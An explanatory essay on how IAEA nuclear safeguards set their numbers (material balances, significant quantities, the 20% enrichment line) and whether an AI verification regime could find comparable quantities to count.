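# What fixes the numbers in nuclear safeguards, and whether AI has anything like them: conservation of mass, significant quantities and conversion times

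## What nuclear safeguards must detect, and the physics behind it

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that uranium and plutonium in civilian use stay there. The materials that fuel power stations can be used in bombs after enough further processing, so countries that promise not to build bombs let inspectors count what they hold. The inspectors work to two numbers. The first is roughly the amount of material needed for one nuclear explosive, and the second is the time it would take to turn that material into the explosive's finished metal parts.

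People who want international rules for advanced AI often cite this system as a model. How well it would work for AI depends on where the two numbers came from, which takes a little physics and treaty law to explain.

### The physics in brief

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and physicists call the variants isotopes. The two that matter most here are uranium-235 and the slightly heavier uranium-238. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

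Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, usually after it absorbs a neutron. It releases a great deal of energy and, typically, two or three new neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which are called fissile isotopes. Only fast neutrons can split uranium-238, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

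A small lump of fissile material has a lot of surface for its volume, so a large share of its neutrons escape. The critical mass is the smallest mass that keeps enough neutrons inside to sustain a chain reaction. It depends on the shape and surroundings as well as the material, so neither plutonium nor uranium has a single critical mass.

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, which takes large and specialised equipment. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low enriched (LEU) and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched (HEU). Most power reactors run on fuel below 5%. The 20% threshold is a convention that follows a real physical trend, but nothing abrupt happens to uranium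 at that point.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 in reactor fuel captures a neutron and then decays twice to become plutonium-239. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it.

The IAEA uses these facts to sort all nuclear material into two classes. Direct use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation. It consists of plutonium, HEU and uranium-233. Indirect use material needs one of those steps first. This class includes LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium (what remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235) and thorium, a metal from which a reactor can breed uranium-233. Plutonium inside spent fuel counts as direct use material, although according to the IAEA glossary it would take more time and effort to convert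 than separated plutonium. Plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238 is excluded from the direct use class.

### Who inspects whom

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive, keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five need not accept safeguards, but each has offered some civilian plants for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA inspects only the plants and supplies there that are named in an agreement.

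IAEA inspections take place under safeguards agreements that each country signs with the agency, not under the treaty itself. The IAEA counted 191 states with an agreement in force on 30 June 2025. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had since brought theirs into force. The great majority of safeguards agreements are "comprehensive", which means they cover everything nuclear in the country's peaceful activities. They follow the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153 (Information Circular 153).

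A committee of IAEA member states wrote the template between June 1970 and March 1971, and bargaining partly determined what it chose to count. According to Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada pressed for strict rules and wide access. The countries of Euratom, the Western European atomic energy community, wanted less intrusion. They succeeded in limiting safeguards to nuclear material, where the IAEA's earlier rules had also covered plants and equipment, and in confining routine inspections to points in each plant agreed in advance. Uranium exporters got their concentrated ore exempted from inspection. The committee rejected Japan's proposal that the IAEA check only that a country was running its own control system, without checking the system's findings.

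The resulting system is more like an audit than policing. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors then test them. The template for safeguards agreements also lets inspectors take their own measurements, a right that both the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on.

### What paragraph 28 leaves open

Paragraph 28 of the template defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons, to other nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, read this as a technical restatement of the purpose in paragraph 2, which is to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

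The words "purposes unknown" in that translation broaden what counts as diversion. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, says "diversion" is not a term of art and explains it as using material under a peaceful-use commitment for a prohibited purpose, which for NPT members means making nuclear explosives. Under the IAEA's glossary, removing material from peaceful activities for unknown purposes is also diversion in countries with comprehensive agreements. This broader definition suits inspectors better, because they can measure that plutonium is missing but not why it was removed.

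INFCIRC/153 never specifies how much missing material would be a "significant quantity", or how quickly it would have to be detected for the detection to be "timely". The document closes with nineteen definitions of other terms, some of them very exact. A "man-year of inspection" is 300 days on which one inspector has access to a facility for no more than eight hours. An "effective kilogram" is a unit for comparing nuclear materials. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, while a kilogram of uranium counts as the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 20% counts as 0.04. The negotiators used this unit to decide which sites count as facilities and how much inspection a plant can expect.

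The IAEA filled the gap later. *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983), a booklet for general readers, lists four numbers that inspectors need before they can plan: a significant quantity, a detection time, a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm. It says these "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy has to enter into the choice. The IAEA had reported the values then in use to its Board of Governors as provisional in the safeguards report for 1977. The current values are in the 2022 glossary, including a significant quantity of 8 kg for plutonium and conversion times from about a week to a year. The foreword says the glossary has no legal status.

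Two of the booklet's four numbers are probabilities that describe how sure an inspector has to be, and any kind of inspection needs them. Apart from these, paragraph 28 requires three decisions before anyone can inspect.

Safeguards rules must settle what inspectors count, how much of it matters, and how soon they must detect its removal. Under the negotiated text, inspectors count nuclear material, but not material still in mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The rules need a threshold amount because no measurement is perfect, and inspectors who raised an alarm over every missing gram would never stop. Detection must also be timely, since finding out that a country removed plutonium three years ago may be too late to be useful.

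An inspection system for AI would need the same three decisions. Its designers could count the specialised chips on which companies train AI models, the computation those chips perform, or copies of a trained model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. They might define the amount that matters as a quantity of computation or a level of dangerous ability. The deadline would have to depend on how long it takes to get from a broken rule to harm. The designers might also be able to settle one decision but not another. For example, inspectors might be able to count something very well while nobody knows how much of it is dangerous, or engineers might agree on what is dangerous but have nothing to count.

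### Why an inspector wants something conserved

Nuclear inspectors had a large advantage in the first of those decisions because what they count is very nearly conserved. A quantity is conserved if its total inside a boundary can change only by the amount that crosses the boundary.

Cash in a shop till works this way. The money in the drawer in the morning, plus what customers paid in, minus what went out in change and refunds, is what the drawer should hold at closing time. If the drawer is £50 short, either someone took £50 or someone recorded a payment wrongly. The owner learns this without having watched any sales, and she doesn't need to know who did it or why before she starts asking questions.

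INFCIRC/153 applies the same arithmetic to uranium and plutonium. It divides a country's nuclear sites into areas. For each area, the plant's operator adds receipts to the opening stock and subtracts shipments to get the book inventory, in the template's terms, then measures the material actually present, the physical inventory. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". This material balance is the core of the method. Under paragraph 29, material accountancy is a measure of fundamental importance, and seals and cameras have a complementary role. Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's work in each area is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for over a period, with the limits of accuracy.

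Uranium and plutonium are not strictly conserved in a running reactor, because fission destroys some atoms and neutron capture turns others into plutonium. The template records these changes in the accounts as "nuclear loss" and "nuclear production". Inspectors can work without perfect conservation as long as every gain or loss happens in a known way, at a known kind of place, and leaves a trace that someone can check.

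Few dangerous things meet even that weaker standard. According to the 1983 booklet, governments singled out nuclear material for international inspection partly because it is easy to account for. It argues that most nuclear materials are easy to detect and measure accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria. In the early years the materials were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. Bacteria also multiply, so a correct count on Monday puts no limit on what someone has by Friday. The till would fail in the same way if a cashier could make perfect copies of the banknotes, because the drawer could balance every evening while the copies were somewhere else.

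Counting the till won't catch a cashier who pockets a payment without ringing up the sale, because the drawer still balances. Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness for two decades. According to Hibbs and colleagues, inspectors concentrated on the material and plants that countries had declared until 1991, out of habit rather than because the law required it. The discovery of undeclared nuclear material and facilities in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, then showed how much this approach could miss. In February 1992, the IAEA's Board confirmed that inspectors must check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997, it approved a model for an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force,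 according to a statement to the Board by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna.

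## Why uranium and plutonium can be counted

Uranium changes form several times on its way from the mine to the reactor. Mines sell it as a powdered concentrate, enrichment plants take it in as uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed, and most reactors run on ceramic pellets of uranium dioxide. The total weight changes at each step as the uranium gains or loses fluorine or oxygen atoms. For example, 1,000 kg of uranium makes about 1,480 kg of hexafluoride or about 1,130 kg of dioxide. The amount of uranium stays the same because chemical reactions rearrange only the outer electrons of atoms and don't change the number of protons, which is what makes an atom uranium.

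Operators therefore record the element, not the compound. Under the IAEA's rules, they report plutonium in grams of plutonium, whatever it is mixed with. For enriched uranium, they report both the total grams of uranium and the grams of fissile uranium-235 and uranium-233 within that total. For natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, they need only report one figure, in kilograms. Reporting two figures for enriched uranium makes the accounts much harder to falsify, as the arithmetic of an enrichment plant shows.

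### The changes that do happen

Only fission, neutron capture and radioactive decay change the number of uranium or plutonium atoms. Decay slowly turns all of them into other elements. Fission and capture need a dense supply of neutrons, so in practice they happen on a large scale only in reactors, although the IAEA's definitions also cover accelerators, which can make neutrons by firing particles at a target.

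Decay happens everywhere and needs no equipment, but it is extremely slow for most of these isotopes. The half-life, the time in which half of an isotope's atoms decay, is about 700 million years for uranium-235 and about 24,000 years for plutonium-239. A tonne of plutonium-239 therefore loses about 29 g in a year.

Plutonium-241 decays much faster. A US government product sheet, *Plutonium-241* (2024), gives its half-life as 14.329 years. Almost all of it turns into americium-241, which IAEA accounts don't treat as nuclear material, so the recorded amount of plutonium in a store falls even if nobody removes any. The US National Academies assume that plutonium from reactor fuel is about 5.6% plutonium-241. A tonne of this plutonium would lose about 2.6 kg in its first year and about 21 kg in ten years, more than twice the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon.

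An unexplained loss of that size would be alarming, but anyone who knows the plutonium's composition can predict this one. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how well physicists know the half-life of plutonium-241. According to Wellum, Verbruggen and Kessel (2009), in *A New Evaluation of the Half-life of 241Pu*, the decay of this isotope is usually the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of how much plutonium remains after storage. Using measurements spanning 30 years, they corrected the earlier value to 14.325 years, give or take 0.024. In the example, that margin changes the ten-year loss by less than 30 g. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, also subtracts decayed plutonium-241 when it estimates how much plutonium power reactors have discharged.

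The books treat these changes much like deliveries. The IAEA gives each kind of inventory change a two-letter code. Nuclear production is an increase, like a receipt. Nuclear loss, which includes decay in storage, is a decrease, like a shipment. In symbols, the material balance is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB is the physical inventory at the start, X is the sum of the increases, Y is the sum of the decreases and PE is the physical inventory at the end. If nothing enters or leaves the store with a tonne of plutonium for a year, the sum is 1,000 + 0 − 2.6, so the operator should find 997.4 kg. An operator who forgot about decay would report 2.6 kg missing.

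However, the operator calculates a nuclear loss rather than weighing it, and a calculated entry can hide a theft. An operator who had removed 2 kg could claim that the plutonium contained more plutonium-241 than it did, and the balance would close. The IAEA calls entries that can be adjusted this way "MUF tuners". The defence is to check the figures behind them, in this case by measuring the isotopes in the plutonium.

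### The arithmetic of an enrichment plant

The double entry is easiest to see in an enrichment plant, which separates uranium into two streams without creating or destroying any. Natural uranium goes in as the feed. The product comes out with a higher share of uranium-235, and the waste, usually called tails, comes out with a lower share.

Every kilogram of uranium that goes in has to come out in one stream or the other. If F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, then

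F = P + W

The same is true of the uranium-235 on its own. If x_F, x_P and x_W are its shares in the three streams, then

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, which is ordinary fuel for a power reactor. The natural feed is 0.711% uranium-235, and the plant leaves 0.25% in the waste. Replacing W with F − P in the second equation gives

F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W) = 1,000 × 4.25 / 0.461

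which is about 9,220 kg of feed. The waste is whatever doesn't become product, about 8,220 kg.

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 9,219 | 0.711% | 65.55 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4.5% | 45.00 |
| Waste | 8,219 | 0.25% | 20.55 |

Both columns of kilograms add up. The product and the waste together contain 65.55 kg of uranium-235, the same as the feed.

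Now suppose the operator secretly removes 200 kg of the product and declares only 800 kg. Adding 200 kg to the declared waste would make the total uranium match the feed, but the uranium-235 would still not match. The 8,419 kg of declared waste, at 0.25%, would contain only about 21 kg of uranium-235. With the 36 kg in the declared product, the declared uranium-235 comes to 57 kg, about 8.5 kg less than the 65.5 kg that went in.

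The operator could close that gap with one more lie, by declaring that the waste contained 0.35% uranium-235 instead of 0.25%. But the waste is sitting in steel cylinders in the yard, and an inspector who sends a sample to a laboratory will find 0.25%. To make the cylinders match the declaration, the operator would have to put back the 200 kg of uranium, containing 9 kg of uranium-235, that it took out.

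The inspector could find this out from weights and samples taken where uranium enters and leaves the plant, without access to the machinery. This is convenient because companies closely guard the design of their enrichment equipment.

Conservation of mass also limits how much weapons material a whole country can make. Each kilogram of uranium-235 requires at least 140 kg of natural uranium, however good the technology. Plutonium is also made from uranium. Branger et al., in *Science & Global Security*, describe the supply of natural uranium as a significant constraint on what a country making nuclear weapons can produce, whether it takes the plutonium or the HEU route. Analysts outside a country can use that supply to check their estimates of its stocks.

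### Heat as a record of plutonium

Reactors are harder to account for because the amount of plutonium inside them increases. Spent fuel is also too radioactive for anyone to simply open it and weigh the plutonium, so the operator calculates the amount, starting from the heat the reactor has produced.

Splitting one gram of uranium or plutonium releases roughly one megawatt-day of heat, so a reactor's total heat output gives the number of fissions. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, one of which has to keep the chain reaction going. Some of the rest escape, and the coolant, structure and fuel absorb others without any fission. At best, that leaves about one neutron per fission to turn an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium and uranium atoms weigh nearly the same, so a reactor can make roughly a gram of plutonium for each gram of fuel it splits, or a gram per megawatt-day.

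The physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak give this rule of thumb for natural-uranium reactors in their book *Megawatts and Megatons* (2002), in a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*. Their example is the first large American production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, which ran at 250 megawatts and made about 100 kg of plutonium a year. The rule gives a similar figure, 91 kg, for 250 megawatts over 365 days.

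Power reactors produce much less than one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day because their fuel stays in the reactor for years, and much of the plutonium that forms in it undergoes fission too. An inspector can therefore use about one gram per megawatt-day as a rough ceiling. A research reactor that ran at 10 megawatts for 300 days produced 3,000 megawatt-days of heat, so it cannot have made much more than 3 kg of plutonium, whatever its operator put inside it.

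The ceiling is only as reliable as the record of the heat. IAEA rules require reactor operators to log the total thermal energy produced, along with the other data needed to work out nuclear production and loss. An operator might understate the heat, so the IAEA can measure power independently, with a neutron detector outside the reactor's shielding or with instruments on the cooling system. The second method relies on another conservation law, that of energy. Nearly all the heat from the core goes into the coolant, so the IAEA can calculate the power from the water's flow rate and rise in temperature. A 10-megawatt reactor warms about 240 kg of water by 10°C every second. The IAEA uses this method mainly at research reactors, where it can help show whether the operator has been irradiating undeclared material to make plutonium.

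A reactor that has produced little heat can't have made much plutonium. If it has produced a lot of heat, inspectors still have to check whether anyone has taken any plutonium. Fuel enters and leaves most reactors in the same sealed assemblies, so inspectors count the assemblies, check their identity and look for signs of tampering. At these reactors, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be exactly zero.

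### Recognising the material

This assumes that the inspector can tell what is in a drum. A dishonest operator could fill it with another heavy metal and keep the weight right. The substitution would be difficult to hide because uranium and plutonium give off radiation that depends on the nucleus, and chemical treatment does not change that radiation.

Each isotope that emits gamma rays does so at its own set of energies, so a detector held near a closed container can identify the isotopes inside and often measure the enrichment of uranium. Thick shielding can block the rays, but heavy shielding is itself a reason to look inside. Some plutonium isotopes also fission spontaneously, and each fission releases its neutrons almost at the same instant. A detector that counts neutrons arriving together can separate them from background neutrons, and the rate of these coincidences shows how much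 plutonium is there. Uranium rarely fissions spontaneously, so instruments for measuring it include a small neutron source to trigger fissions.

Plutonium also gives off heat, which inspectors can measure by putting a sample in a calorimeter. They can then calculate the mass of plutonium if they know the mixture of isotopes and the amount of americium. Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov radiation, and an inspector above the storage pond can use a viewing device to see the glow and tell irradiated fuel from other objects.

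The isotope mixture also gives information about where the material came from. The National Academies' reference figures are about 60% plutonium-239 and 24% plutonium-240 for reactor plutonium, and about 94% and 6% for weapons plutonium. Plutonium that spends longer in a reactor absorbs more neutrons and builds up more of the heavier isotopes, so a laboratory can easily tell the two kinds apart.

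Decay can also show when plutonium was last purified. The plutonium-241 in the US product sheet is about 71% plutonium and 29% americium by weight, and 61% of the plutonium is plutonium-241. If the sellers started with purified plutonium and all the americium has formed since, about 40% of the original plutonium-241 has decayed, which takes a little over ten years at a half-life of 14.3 years. If a laboratory finds much less americium than a country's account of its plutonium implies, it has evidence that somebody purified the material more recently than the country said.

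Inspectors can also use these methods on dust, which carries the same signatures as larger amounts of material. They wipe equipment and walls with clean cotton cloths, and the IAEA's laboratories and their partners look for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. One technique exposes the particles to neutrons, so that any containing fissile isotopes leave visible tracks in a detector. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, can then measure the isotopes in a single particle. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 4.5% and a particle on its floor is 60% uranium-235, the country will have to explain the discrepancy.

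Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that these samples had greatly improved the IAEA's ability to detect HEU production since they became a standard tool in 1995. Cochran (2005) quotes his reasoning in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Miller argued that enrichment plants can hardly avoid releasing some particles and that the analysis is very precise. The results can mislead, since second-hand equipment can carry dust with it, but they give inspectors evidence that doesn't come from the operator's records.

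### Where the accounts fall short

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares material accounting to bank accounting, but warns that the two differ greatly in how they determine amounts. Bank staff can count notes exactly, but a plant that handles powders, liquids and gases has to measure its material.

Powder settles in cracks and corners of the equipment, scrap is difficult to measure, and every scale has some error, so the IAEA expects large processing plants to report some material unaccounted for even when everyone is honest. In its handbook, the IAEA treats this figure as an estimate of what might have been available for diversion, not as a sign that any diversion occurred. Its expected error for an enrichment plant is about 0.2%, or roughly 18 kg of uranium on the 9,220 kg of feed in the example, which is far less than the 200 kg that the operator tried to hide.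 For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the expected error is 1%, and the material is much more dangerous. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, considered a plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and estimated that the smallest loss accounting alone could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than thirty times the 8 kg threshold. The IAEA also uses seals, cameras and more frequent checks. Kuperman and his colleagues consider these useful but no substitute for better accounts, because cameras and seals cannot cover all the pipes, valves and tanks in such a plant.

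Better instruments can shrink the residue, but they don't help with uranium that was never recorded. The accounts begin with an initial report, which the country itself writes and sends to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. Every later balance starts from that report, so if the country leaves material out, the balances will still close, because that material is missing from both sides of the sum.

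The enrichment plant example shows that material accounting can completely miss undeclared uranium. Suppose the operator wants 200 kg of undeclared product and, this time, leaves the declared uranium alone. The operator brings in about 1,840 kg of undeclared natural uranium, runs it through the plant, and removes the 200 kg of product along with about 1,640 kg of waste. The declared feed, product and waste are all genuine, and both equations hold for them. The equations also hold separately for the undeclared uranium, which no inspector has seen.

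Material accounting did not reveal Iraq's undeclared programme, discovered in 1991, because the accounts never included its uranium. Inspectors regularly visited the declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place, while Iraq was working to enrich the undeclared uranium, partly on the same site.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy, gave inspection an important role. But it warned that inspection would not be enough if governments otherwise ran their own nuclear industries without control (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

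Undeclared uranium also has to come from somewhere, so one remedy is to monitor the supply. Under the Additional Protocol, countries tell the IAEA where their uranium mines and ore-processing plants are, how much these sites could produce in a year and how much the country currently produces. According to the IAEA handbook, this doesn't require detailed accounting, so inspectors can compare the figures with a country's known activities but cannot use them to check that all the material is accounted for. Accounts also go out of date when inspectors lose access to the material, as happened with Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025.

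The accounts also don't measure a plant's capacity. Most modern enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. The industry measures this separation in separative work units, and the 1,000 kg of product in the example takes about 6,900 of them. A plant that declared an annual capacity of 6,900 units but could do 10,000 would be able to make another 450 kg or so of 4.5% uranium each year, if it had undeclared feed. Capacity is a rate and isn't conserved. Unused work doesn't build up as a stock that an inspector could measure, so no such stock shrinks when a centrifuge runs secretly. Counting computing chips likewise doesn't show how heavily they have been used.

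Miller argued that this was a real gap. In the passage that Cochran quotes, he wrote that the IAEA could not verify the capacity that a centrifuge plant's operator declared. Inspectors visited about once a month for several days. After they left, an operator who had understated the plant's capacity could feed in undeclared uranium and make extra LEU. Swipe samples would be little help, because particles from the extra LEU would look just like those from the declared product. Miller worried that the extra LEU could feed a second, hidden enrichment plant. That plant could be considerably smaller than one that started from natural uranium, and small centrifuge plants are already hard to find because they use little power and release very little into the air.

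## How much material counts as enough for a weapon

An inspector can tell from a nuclear plant's accounts that 3 kg of plutonium is missing, but not whether 3 kg is enough for a weapon. To judge this, inspectors use the significant quantity, or SQ.

The IAEA glossary defines an SQ as the approximate amount of a material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". Under this cautious definition, the SQ for plutonium is 8 kg, though one country's first attempt might need more and a more skilled country might need less.

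| Material | Significant quantity | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | All isotopes count together |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | Only this isotope counts |
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 27 kg of uranium at 93%, or 125 kg at 20% |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium | About 1,670 kg of uranium at 4.5% |
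| Thorium | 20 t of thorium | The whole element counts |

The store with a tonne of plutonium in the previous section loses 2.6 kg a year to decay, about a third of an SQ. The 200 kg of reactor-grade uranium that the dishonest operator tried to hide contained 9 kg of uranium-235, only about an eighth of an SQ.

Inspectors use the SQ to decide how thoroughly to check, for example how many containers to measure. At each plant, they aim to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more, either at once or in small amounts over the accounting period. A country that takes less than one SQ for weapons, such as 1 kg of plutonium, has still broken its agreement, and the missing kilogram must be counted in the material balance.

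### Why it is not a critical mass

The SQ is less physical than people often assume. In November 2025, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is commonly understood as roughly the amount of material in one Nagasaki-type weapon. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, replied that this reading is wrong, as is the other common one, that the SQ is the minimum amount needed for a bomb.

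A significant quantity (SQ) describes a stock of material that a country could divert but has not yet made into anything. It is not the same as a critical mass, which physicists can measure in a laboratory. Every working reactor contains at least a critical mass of fuel without exploding.

Some of that stock would never reach the finished weapon, because making metal parts wastes material. The SQ includes an allowance for these losses, and according to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, the smallest mass needed for an explosive chain reaction is lower than the SQ. The IAEA's definitions don't give the size of the allowance, so nobody can subtract it from the 8 kg to get a physical constant.

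The threshold still depends heavily on physics. A few grams of plutonium can't sustain a chain reaction, so the threshold has to be well above that. A chain reaction takes less plutonium or uranium-233 than uranium-235, and the IAEA's figures follow that order, at 8 kg for the first two and 25 kg for uranium-235.

### Where the values came from

The template for safeguards agreements left "significant quantities" undefined. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts that advises the IAEA's Director General, worked on the numbers for several years and submitted them in 1977 as provisional guidelines.

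SAGSI seems to have worked from existing values. In *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1980), the IAEA wrote that the group had "confirmed on a preliminary basis" values that IAEA staff were already using. The article lists those values beside an older set of "threshold amounts", the approximate quantity of material needed for one explosive device. The figures in both sets are 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for HEU.

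The IAEA has cited a 1967 United Nations report as its source for the threshold amounts, so the 8 kg figure goes back at least to that year. A group of experts wrote the report for the Secretary-General on the effects of nuclear weapons and the implications of more countries acquiring them. It's hard to establish how they reached the figures, because the IAEA's 1980 article gives them without a calculation and governments kept secret the data that could have confirmed or corrected them.

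The IAEA had estimated the threshold amounts for very pure material, with more than 95% plutonium-239 in the plutonium and more than 90–95% uranium-235 in the uranium. For the SQs, it applied the same numbers to almost all plutonium and to all uranium enriched to 20% or more. Since the amount needed generally rises as purity falls, this made the rule stricter for less pure material than the original estimates required. It also made the rule much simpler, because an inspector can use one number for plutonium without first resolving disputes about its isotopes.

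### From bomb material to ordinary uranium

The figures for indirect use material have to allow for enrichment losses as well as wasted metal. A country with natural uranium must enrich it first, and enrichment always leaves some uranium-235 behind in the waste. The IAEA's 1980 definition of an SQ therefore takes account of "any conversion process involved". This explains why the figure for uranium below 20% is higher than the 25 kg for HEU, but not why it is exactly three times as high.

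In the enrichment plant of the previous section, 31% of the uranium-235 ended up in the waste. If a plant lost the same share on the way to HEU, it would need about 36 kg of uranium-235 in its feed to get 25 kg out. The IAEA's 75 kg is about double that, and would be right for a plant that wasted two thirds of its uranium-235. A larger SQ lets inspectors check less closely, so 75 kg looks lenient for an efficient plant.

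The tonnages are rounded even more. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, which is close to 75 kg. Twenty tonnes of depleted uranium contain only 50 kg if the waste is 0.25% uranium-235, as in the example, and would contain 75 kg only at 0.375%.

These round figures may have a simpler origin. Paragraph 37 of the 1971 template lets a country ask the IAEA to exempt up to 10 t of natural uranium, 20 t of uranium depleted to 0.5% or below, and 20 t of thorium from safeguards. The same tonnages appear in the table of SQs. This doesn't prove that the IAEA copied them, but the negotiators had already agreed that stocks of this size were small enough to exempt.

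Thorium matters only because a reactor can convert it into uranium-233. Making 8 kg of uranium-233 from 20 t of thorium requires converting about one thorium atom in 2,500, so the 20 t figure amounts to an assumption that a country would manage to convert only that small a share of the metal.

### The 20% line

The sharpest step in the table comes at 20% enrichment. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces it to a memorandum on research reactors that an American official wrote in 1954.

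President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that the nuclear powers share their technology for peaceful uses. The United States wanted to sell small research reactors abroad, partly because it hoped larger orders for power reactors would follow. A policy directive of August 1954 required the fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined weapons grade. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had to define it.

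Hafstad gave an estimate that uranium enriched below about 5% couldn't explode in any amount. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory had also advised that 10% uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon, so he recommended treating uranium up to 10% as harmless in any quantity. He was less sure about the range between 10% and 20%. He wrote that a weapon made from 20% uranium "would require the utmost ingenuity", but he didn't think it was impossible. He recommended allowing exports in that range only if each country's total stayed under a cap.

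He had a commercial reason for going as high as 20%. American research reactors ran on uranium at about 93%. Fuel at 20% would need only 20–25% more uranium-235 to do the same job, so buyers would lose little performance. The 20% limit was a compromise between reactors' needs and the risk of bombs, and the cap on quantity was meant to make that compromise safe.

The cap didn't last. American companies were soon selling larger reactors than Hafstad had expected, and the fuel in one could come close to a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% limit as well and began exporting weapons-grade uranium for research reactors. Exports reached almost 2.7 t in 1967 and totaled nearly 18 t by 1978.

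The United States changed its policy in the late 1970s and started a programme to develop reactor fuels enriched to below 20%. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA described enrichment of 20% or less as an internationally recognised and fully adequate barrier to weapons use. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published the same year, put the boundary between direct and indirect use material at 20%. According to Brown and Glaser, governments kept the enrichment limit but forgot the cap on quantity.

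In the memorandum behind the IAEA's classification, Hafstad thought that a country might just manage to make a weapon from enough 20% uranium. The IAEA, however, classes all uranium below 20% as material that a country can't use in an explosive without further enrichment. Brown and Glaser point out this inconsistency.

The amount of uranium in one SQ jumps at the 20% line, although the material itself doesn't change abruptly there. At 20% enrichment, one SQ is 125 kg of uranium. At 19.75%, it's about 380 kg. The template's "effective kilogram", which multiplies the weight of uranium by the square of its enrichment, doesn't jump at 20%, so the IAEA could have used a smoother rule, but two classes are easier to administer than a sliding scale.

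The jump matters more now because developers of several advanced reactors want fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Lyman's 2025 article was about this fuel's proliferation risk, and he thought a recently declassified cable strengthened the case for concern. The arithmetic of enrichment partly supports him, because a plant has done roughly nine-tenths of the separation work needed for weapons-grade material by the time uranium reaches just under 20%. Enriching it the rest of the way need waste very little uranium-235, so a threefold allowance for losses is difficult to justify.

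### Materials at the edge of the rules

Plutonium-238 decays fast enough to stay hot, so space agencies use it to power probes far from the sun. A kilogram of plutonium that is 80% plutonium-238 gives off about 450 watts, compared with two or three watts for weapons plutonium. The heat makes it a very poor weapon material. Under the template, a country can ask the IAEA to exempt plutonium from safeguards if more than 80% of it is plutonium-238.

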